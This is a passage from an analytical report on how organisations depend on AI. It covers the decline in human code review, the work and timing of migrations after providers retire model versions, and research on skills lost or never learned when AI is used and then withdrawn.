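None of these studies followed a team after it gave up its agents, so any estimate of how quickly a team could return to manual work is an inference. But researchers have measured some of the changes that a team would have to undo.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose only about 12% when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double. If the tools disappeared, the developers would lose the whole gain immediately, but plans and deadlines based on the higher output would remain.

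By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

If the company lost AI altogether, it would lose the tools that write and review most of its code. Developers would have fewer new changes to handle, but they would have to maintain code that no second person had checked. Nobody knows how much of that code went entirely unread, because the author of a pull request may have read every line before submitting it. That seems less likely when one person runs many agents at once. In the public AI projects, people working this way got a human review for fewer than 30% of their pull requests, compared with about 50% in early 2024,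 according to *Comprehension Audits*. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI in its open-source sample came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review.

There is some evidence against a coming crisis of unread code. He and colleagues found that the share of changes developers had to reverse stayed flat, and that AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits* found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points between AI and other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. Reviewers may even work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which such code went through 11.8% more rounds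 of human review, though He and colleagues found no such increase. Still, code can work well even if nobody on the team understands it, and the team will only notice this when it has to change the code without AI.

Team size could matter more than any of this, though these studies didn't measure what happens when a firm cuts its developers. The model that Demirer and colleagues use gives a rough idea. Each stage of production combines the code coming in with human effort, and they estimate that one is a poor substitute for the other. If human effort at a stage stays the same, its output compared with before is

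(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code coming in compared with before, and θ is how heavily the stage depends on that code. Suppose θ is 0.5. Three times as much code then raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, because people can't review it any faster. But *half* as much code cuts output by 39%. Demirer and colleagues apply the formula only to gains, and the value of θ here is made up, but it shows how a firm could end up worse off than before it adopted AI. If the firm kept its reviewers and let half of its code writers go, then lost its agents, it would be in the position of the translation agency that had cut its staff.

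Such a firm could hire again, but the new developers would have to learn a program that had grown in the meantime. The program at He and colleagues' company grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. The age of the code would also matter. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in parts of the program begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who maintain old code could probably work much as before, while those working on the newest products would have the most to relearn.

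## How software gets tied to one model version, and what happens when it is retired

Some programs use an AI model to do part of their work. An online shop's program may send every customer's question to a model and post the reply, and an accounting program may use a model to read invoices. When the provider retires the version a program calls, someone has to change the program. That can take five minutes or several weeks, depending on how much of the program its developers built around that version.

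### What ties a program to one version

Every request contains the version's identifier, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". Developers often choose a dated version so that its behaviour stays the same. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for the changes developers made when providers retired models. In 94% of cases they edited the program's source code and not just a settings file, and in 26% they had to change the identifier in three or more files. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), many plugins for website software such as WordPress store the choice of model in the site's database, so a developer who searches only the code will miss it.

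Prompts are harder to change than model names. Developers write them by trial and error, adding "answer in one sentence" because the model rambles, or an example because it misreads dates. These additions correct one model's faults but may make another model perform worse. Kim cites *PromptBridge* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that moving prompts to another model without reworking them substantially reduced accuracy. Kim also cites a case study of Tursio by Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in which the developers had to rework their prompts twice. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring GPT-4-32k, and later gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.5-preview.

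The code that receives the answer may expect a particular format. Suppose the accounting program asks for an invoice total as a bare number and adds it to a ledger. If the new model writes "The total is €1,240", the program may stop or, worse, read the number as 1.24. Providers also change the layout of the answers they deliver. On May 6, 2026, Google announced that one of its programming interfaces would return answers under "steps" instead of "outputs", and that it would remove the old layout on June 8.

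Requests also carry settings, called parameters. One of them, temperature, controls how random the answer is, and many programs set it to zero to make answers more consistent. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 on return an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default, and in October 2026 the company removed the setting from its newest API version, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. OpenAI's GPT-5 let developers ask for "minimal" reasoning, an option missing from the replacements that TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes. A developer who replaces only a retired model's identifier can therefore still get an error. The price may also change. OpenAI recommended that users of GPT-5 mini move to GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs four times as much for the text it reads and two and a half times as much for the text it writes. TecAdmin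 suggests they first try a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna.

A fine-tuned model becomes unavailable when the provider retires its base model, because fine-tuning only adjusts the base model's parameters. The customer still owns the training examples, but has to train another model on them or do without a fine-tuned model.

Programs that search a company's documents often use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The company stores these lists in an index. When someone asks a question, the same model turns it into numbers, and the program finds the closest passages and gives them to a language model to write the answer. Numbers from a different embedding model can't be compared with the old ones, so after a retirement the company can't search its documents this way with new questions until it has put every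 document through the new model. Google shut down its embedding model text-embedding-004 in January 2026 on 42 days' notice.

Agents act by calling tools, such as a function that reads a file. The program that runs the tools has to recognise each call by its name and inputs. In September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which can write code and manage files. The old version created files with a tool called write_file. The new one uses write_to_file, and the inputs have different names. It also edits a file by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Customers whose agents ran on Google's servers mostly only had to change the version name, but those who ran the tools on their own machines had to rewrite the code that handled them. Google gave customers 18 days before it shut the old version down.

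Tests can get tied to a version too. A careful team keeps a list of questions with approved answers and checks the model against it before every change. If the test requires the old model's exact wording, an equally good answer worded differently will fail, and someone has to read it to judge whether it is acceptable. Providers may also retire the software that runs the tests. OpenAI planned to close its testing platform, Evals, on November 30, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. That was 11 days before it was due to shut down GPT-5, when many customers would have wanted to compare models. OpenAI pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

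### Equal scores can hide changed answers

The average score may still mislead a team with a good test suite. Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which Kim cites, compared commercial models item by item and found that overall scores hid questions on which the new model did worse.

Suppose a team tests the old and new models on 1,000 questions and each gets 900 right. Those may not be the same 900. At the extreme, the new model gets wrong 100 questions that the old one got right, and gets right the 100 that the old one missed. Then 200 answers have changed between right and wrong, while the average has stayed at 90%. If the 100 new mistakes all concern refunds, the company's refund desk will notice at once. Its staff may also have learned which kinds of answers the old model tended to get wrong, and still be checking those instead of the kinds the new model gets wrong.

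Ordinary software testing offers limited help because it assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argue that this assumption fails for hosted models, because providers update them, their answers vary from run to run, and small differences in a prompt can change their behaviour. Teams can partly address this by running each question several times and comparing the models question by question. But few developers seem to test that much. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of the messages describing a change mentioned a test suite, and only 11% of the changes added any line that checked the model's output.

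### How much notice providers promise

Providers retire old versions partly to free the hardware that runs them. Anthropic says it needs the capacity for new models. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, as reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Their promises to software customers differ a good deal:

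| Provider | Notice | A request after the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Fails |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fails |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, at least 2 weeks for previews | Fails, or goes to a newer model |

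OpenAI promises at least six months' notice but reserves the right to give less for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters points out that these three months are half the promised minimum and that OpenAI's announcement gives no reason. The promise can also change. In August 2026 the policy did not mention image models separately, and OpenAI was giving six months' notice for those it was then retiring. By November the policy listed image models among those that get three months' notice.

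In 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice before retiring the Claude 2 models and Claude Opus 3, but since December 2025 it has given between 60 and 62 days each time. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release, but customers don't learn the actual date until Anthropic gives notice.

Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights (the parameters) of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. This makes retirement reversible in principle, which matters to researchers who want to repeat an old experiment. But it doesn't help a customer whose program has just stopped working, because someone would have to run the old model, and Anthropic retired it to free up hardware.

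Google's retirement dates are less firm. In February 2026 it gave 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than the two weeks that Kim lists as its minimum for previews. On September 18 it told existing users of the Gemini 2.5 models that these were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on November 2 that requests for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, would go automatically to newer models from December 1.

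Automatic rerouting keeps the program running, but TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the answers, speed and price can all change. No error alerts the developer to check them. Rerouting is plainly better than failing for a program that suggests recipe names, but a hospital that had validated one version for sorting referrals might prefer its program to stop.

How a customer accesses a model can matter more than the provider's policy. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it in the API. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support site when a working product on its Azure cloud would break. An anonymous answer gave March 31 for standard deployments and October 1 for several other kinds. The August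 2024 version of GPT-4o was among those due to be retired in March, more than nine months before OpenAI planned to shut it down on its own platform.

People who use a model through another company's product hear about the model's retirement from that company, if at all. Make, which lets people connect apps into automated "scenarios", told its users that any scenario calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after June 15, 2026. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, it asked them to review their scenarios and choose replacements themselves.

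### Most open-source projects moved after the shutdown

Kim, of Myongji University in Seoul, provides the best evidence of what developers do when they are told a model will be retired. Kim collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 GitHub projects, dated from 2024 to September 2026, whose descriptions named a retired model and used words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". A program then matched 5,139 of them to retirements officially announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that the provider had already shut down, so Kim could check whether the developer had switched models before or after the deadline.

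Of the matched commits, 72% came after the shutdown. But many matches were false, such as commits that only updated a list of models in the documentation. Two researchers read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of migrations made after a shutdown to an estimated 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on how two people judged 300 commits.

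Kim's abstract describes these late changes as coming after the application had started to fail, which overstates the finding. Among the real migrations made after a shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs of something broken, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying up. Applying that 40% to the 82% of migrations made after a shutdown suggests that about a third of all migrations were repairs of something already broken. Some developers had probably stopped using the old model months before they deleted its name, while others may have repaired a failure without mentioning it.

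The slow pace of the late changes also suggests that many of these programs had few users or none. 9% of the changes came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month, while 45% took more than three months. A business that depended on a program would be unlikely to leave it broken that long. Other programs failed without anyone noticing. In about 8% of the real migrations, the program had caught the error and kept running, showing users an apology or an empty result. A program that identified dog breeds from photos answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

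GitHub projects are also not typical of business software. Kim found that popular projects did no better than obscure ones, with a corrected late share between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity. But this doesn't cover companies that keep their code private, which may have staff whose job is to watch for such notices. The method also misses programs that nobody repaired, and counting them would make the results look worse.

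### Does longer notice help?

An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice for the models in the study. In the week after three of its retirements, developers made 25 times as many migrations as in a typical week beforehand. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, in August 2026, and only about 13% of migrations from it were late.

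The cases in between are less tidy. These late shares are not corrected for false matches:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Developers had six months to leave the GPT-4 vision preview, and almost all of those in the data migrated late. Kim estimates that making the notice period about 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. If that held for Anthropic, doubling its notice period would only reduce the share of late migrations from 89% to about 76%.

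The result for the Assistants API is probably due in part to the type of product. To leave it, developers had to rewrite the part of their program that used it, and people are more likely to plan a rewrite than a one-line name change. No other retirement in the comparison combined a full year's notice with a firm date, so the data can't separate the effect of the notice's length from that of the product type.

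A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers switch models. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026. Developers moved away from it at a steady 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no rush before the deadline and no surge in repairs after it. Kim can't tell whether this was because the date moved or because few of these projects depended on the model.

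Some developers may also have had a reason to wait, because OpenAI kept changing the replacement it recommended. In August 2026 it told users of GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by December 1, according to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Sol. A team that reworked and tested its prompts in August had a program that would keep working after the shutdown, but on a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. If the team had waited until December, it could have tested once, with ten days left before the shutdown.

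### What a migration takes

The amount of work depended strongly on what kind of program it was. Kim sorted the changes by the code they contained and counted the lines that developers added:

| Type of program | Changes counted | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from documents | 307 | 7 | 155 |
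| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Among the migrations the two readers confirmed as real, prompt-only programs needed a median of 7 added lines, while the medians for the other types ranged from 224 to 411. The gap between simple and complicated programs therefore looks reliable, but the order among the complicated ones is less certain, especially with only 62 fine-tuned cases. Line counts also leave out much of the work and computing time. A developer can write six lines in a few minutes and then spend a week checking the new model's answers. Rebuilding an embedding index may need little new code but a lot of computing time.

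Developers of complicated programs were about as likely to be late as everyone else. Previous experience of a retirement didn't seem to help either. In the 85 projects that went through more than one, the late share was 73% both the first time and afterwards, though changes for later retirements came sooner after the shutdown. Some programs already had an abstraction layer, which is code that translates requests so that one program can use several models. The layer kept the change small, with a median of 20 added lines, but someone still had to know that the change was needed, and 70% of those changes came late.

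Among the developers who named their new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose programs had broken were no more likely to move to a competitor. Those who stayed may have liked the provider's newer model, or they may have found it easier to move within one company. Providers seem to lose few customers when they retire a version, so they have little commercial reason to keep old versions running.

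AI tools may themselves have made these migrations easier. 43% of the matched commits list a coding assistant as co-author, though Kim draws no conclusion from this. If the assistants were withdrawn too, developers would have to do all of the work by hand.

### One retirement, two programs

The same retirement can cost one customer much more than another. OpenAI shut down GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, on October 23, 2026. Suppose two companies had each used it to sort 600 customer emails a day into categories. The first had written a prompt that described the categories, while the second had fine-tuned the model on thousands of emails that its staff had already sorted.

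OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Luna as the substitute for the ordinary model. A developer at the first company changes the identifier, removes a parameter that the new model rejects, tests the new model on a few hundred old emails and adjusts the prompt where the results look wrong. This might take four hours.

The second company's choices are worse. OpenAI named GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement base model for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, but it had already announced on October 1 that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down on April 1, 2027. The second company could instead train GPT-4.1 mini on its sorted emails. OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service in stages, but active customers could still start new training until January 6, 2027. On October 14, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 mini and all its fine-tunes would shut down on January 14, so a fine-tune finished on October 23 would have lasted 83 days.

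Digital Matters concludes that customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. The second company can put its categories and some sorted emails into a prompt, as the first company did, or train an open-weight model and run it itself. It still has the emails, the most valuable part of what it had, but it has to rebuild what it made from them. Suppose this takes 60 hours of work over three weeks.

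If both companies learn of the retirement only when their programs fail, someone has to sort the emails by hand in the meantime. At 30 seconds each, 600 emails take five hours:

| Cost of the retirement | Prompt-only company | Fine-tuned company |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by hand until the replacement works | 5 hours (1 working day) | 75 hours (15 working days) |
| Migration | 4 hours | 60 hours |
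| Lasting loss | Probably little | Perhaps 18 more wrongly sorted emails a day |

The hours are invented, and the last figure is based on the replacement sorting 94% of emails correctly, compared with 97% for the fine-tuned model. If both companies had used OpenAI's six months' notice, they would have avoided sorting emails by hand, and the first would have spent 4 hours and the second 60. Notice can remove the interruption loss completely, but it leaves the migration work and the lasting loss, which is most of the damage for the second company.

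### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

GPT-4.1 nano was one of many models that OpenAI retired that day. On April 22 the company had emailed developers a list that included the remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o, and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts 17 identifiers, six of them for fine-tuned models. Kim calls the notice the largest of its kind to date, but left it out of the results on timing because the study was finished before the shutdown.

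Developers had 184 days' notice, but the notice was not easy to follow. They discussed it in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The email had included, by mistake, an embedding model that OpenAI was not retiring. One developer found that the list also included a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already shut down in March. A speech model due to be retired in July disappeared from OpenAI's website and then reappeared.

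Owners of fine-tunes had particular reason to be confused. When OpenAI retired some base models in earlier years, it let customers keep using the fine-tunes they had built on them. Digital Matters noticed that this promise, written in 2023, was still on the same web page as the 2026 list. Someone with a fine-tune of GPT-3.5 could have concluded from it that the retirement didn't affect their model, when the model would stop working on October 23.

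Several developers on the forum were angry. One urged OpenAI not to shut down the fine-tuned models in particular, because many people had spent so much time adapting them. Another threatened to switch to Mistral, a French AI company, or to Chinese or open-source models rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again. Such complaints are a poor guide to how many customers leave, since few developers in Kim's data changed provider. But people who have lost a fine-tuned model have more reason to leave than most, because they have to rebuild it whether they stay or switch.

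OpenAI kept to the date. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that the models were gone and that applications still calling them needed updating. Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications that failed. A days-long failure of a large public service would probably have made the news, so the biggest customers may well have moved in time. Smaller failures could easily have gone unreported. In the comparison above, the share of late migrations after about six months' notice ranged from 59% to 97%, and nearly half of all late changes took more than three months. If developers behaved similarly this time, many repairs would not appear on GitHub until 2027.

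The shutdown does show that a provider can withdraw a model after years of use. OpenAI released the oldest GPT-4 version on the list in June 2023 and switched it off on schedule 40 months later, despite the complaints. It could do so because it offered newer models in its place and had given customers half a year to move.

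## Loss of skills and staff needed to work without AI

Customers who lost GPT-4 in October 2026 could move to a newer model. If a withdrawal leaves no other model to use, people have to do the work themselves, and they may no longer be able to. Some will have let the skill fade or never learned it. Other firms, such as the translation agency that let a third of its translators go, will have let skilled staff go because they thought they no longer needed them.

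Researchers can measure the loss of skill by giving people AI, taking it away and testing them. A poor result can mean that people have lost the skill or that they never learned it. A doctor who did a job well for 20 years and does it worse after a few months with AI may only need some practice, but a student who got through a course with AI and then fails the exam may have to learn the skill from the beginning.

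### Doctors who had the skill before AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, switching it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from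 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was about as large after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This is the best evidence that AI can erode a skill people already have, and there is little else like it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly showed such a loss.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks the adjustments probably didn't remove all the differences between the two groups of patients. She also notes that the study didn't record how long the doctors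 spent looking. They may have hurried because they had 74% more examinations to do.

The results *with* AI add to this doubt. When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the old rate of 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But the rate with AI would also be low if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

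Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing a withdrawal. Their 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels in the two studies aren't directly comparable:

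| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians lost no measurable skill, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They had also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but that remaining gain disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's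 average. The inexperienced doctors had also been practising for more than a year by then, which could hide a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days and may have got used to its help, while the Norwegians knew it was gone. In that case, doctors might regain their skill after a withdrawal, and the damage would count toward the interruption loss, not the lasting loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian researchers cite, also found that detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced.

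The software may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, though the study included only six endoscopists.

### Students and programmers who had yet to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths. It ran for four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third group had no AI.

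The chatbot raised pupils' grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the pupils then took a test without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

These pupils were still learning the topics, so the chatbot probably kept them from acquiring a skill rather than eroding one they already had. The experiment covered only four sessions at one school, and it doesn't show whether the pupils caught up later.

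In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working programmers. They asked 52 of them, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50%, compared with 65% for the others, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The assistant users were also hardly any faster, taking 23 minutes to the others' 25. They had used the library without learning much about it, so without the AI they could probably still write ordinary Python but would struggle to fix their own Trio code.

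The software engineer Goedecke objects in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Excluding those participants, the AI users were 25% faster. He also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model. Anthropic, which funded the work, says that participants knew a quiz would follow but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible, which may have discouraged some from studying the code.

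Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may learn more overall if they do more tasks. Suppose a programmer learns 75% as much per task with AI. She breaks even if she does a third more tasks, so the cautious estimate in He et al. of 46% more pull requests would put her slightly ahead. But she only gains if the extra tasks teach her new things. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase by hand, and a programmer who knows a little about many parts of a program may be unable to repair any of them alone.

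### Does AI always get in the way of learning?

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI improved learning in an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.

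About a week later, the students took another test and wrote another essay without AI. The group that had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 points higher on the test than the others, who averaged 50%. If AI had no effect, a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the lasting benefit is plausible but uncertain. The gain on the first test is also slightly suspect because more students in the AI group broke the rules, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a fifth of that gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

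Study time may explain part of the difference between this result and the others. Both groups at Middlebury spent about the same time on their topic, and the AI users spent more of it reading and searching. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, those without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one of the tasks, nearly twice as long as those with AI. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line of the code they had handed in, compared with 4% of the others. The extra time alone may explain some of that gap.

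How people use AI also seems to affect how much they learn. The Middlebury students who had AI write their essays got better marks on them at the time but had no advantage a week later, while those who asked it to explain things kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who handed over the whole task averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%.

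The participants chose these approaches themselves, so more motivated or capable people may have chosen the better ones, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns. Shen and Tamkin also had only 26 AI users across the six approaches. Self-selection is also a problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles. Once AI was gone, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 puzzle items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The people who asked for help may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

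An employer can't easily tell from work done with AI which staff have learned the skills themselves. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other has used it instead of practising. The data suggest that the supervised contests admit programmers who have practised and screen out those who haven't. A firm could test its staff's skills in the same way, by having them do some of their work without AI before they have to.

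### When people only lose what AI had added

Some people return to roughly their earlier performance when they lose access to AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 Chinese students spend a week doing creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. Half of them used ChatGPT from the second to the sixth day, and their ideas were more original and more useful than those of the other half. On the seventh day, nobody had ChatGPT, and most of the advantage disappeared. A follow-up a month later gave much the same result.

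After losing access to ChatGPT, the students who had used it didn't fall below the others. Liu and colleagues describe them as dependent on it, but they were no worse off than before they adopted it. The paper's text reports no differences after the withdrawal, though its table of tests shows the ChatGPT group slightly ahead on a couple of measures. Five days may have been too short for a skill to fade.

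One effect remained a month later. The ideas of students who had used ChatGPT still resembled each other more than those of the other group, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33 on a scale where 1 means identical. The harm from this is hard to estimate, but a company that wants many different ideas from its staff might not get them back by taking away the chatbot.

### Two companies that changed their minds about staff

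The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a pilot of two people who worked from home at hours they chose.

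Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21 the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs, and offered to let the 45 people stay.

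Commonwealth Bank needed only weeks to reverse course because its staff were still there or had only just left. Klarna changed direction after 15 months, when it could still hire plenty of experienced customer service agents. These agents are relatively easy to replace, since many companies employ them and a new one can usually start after a few weeks of training.

Both companies also still had their AI. Klarna's assistant kept answering most customers while the company tried out two new human agents, so Klarna never had to replace the work of 700 people at once. If it had lost the assistant overnight, it would have needed that many people immediately, perhaps while competitors that had lost their own assistants were trying to hire the same agents.

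### Are fewer people learning the work?

Employers can only hire experienced people back if someone has trained them. Using the payroll records of millions of American workers, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

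The update's title suggests that AI hasn't pushed workers in general out of their jobs. The gap is among people at the start of their careers, and it is easy to overlook because a firm that stops hiring beginners still has its experienced staff and may not notice a shortage until they begin to retire. If, for ten years, 81 people enter an occupation for every 100 who would otherwise have done so, there will be about a fifth fewer people with up to ten years' experience. The occupation would need fewer of these missing workers if AI kept doing part of the work, but it might need all of them if AI were withdrawn.

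Remote work could also explain the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a screen, so people can do most of them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced staff, and a firm whose experienced staff work from home may decide that beginners are too much trouble to train. The first Canaries study found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole decline. The timing also fits AI somewhat better, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022. But interest rates rose and technology hiring slumped at about the same time, so the timing alone can't show that AI caused the gap.

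Whether firms hire fewer beginners because of AI or because of remote work, fewer people learn to do the work without AI. A withdrawal would give firms a reason to hire beginners again if AI had been doing their tasks. But if remote work was the cause, firms would still be reluctant to train beginners, even though they would need more skilled people.

### How long it takes to train an endoscopist

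Research on colonoscopy training gives an idea of how long it might take to rebuild a skilled workforce. Pedersen and colleagues cite thresholds of 325 colonoscopies for a trainee to reach an adequate detection rate in male patients and 539 in female patients.

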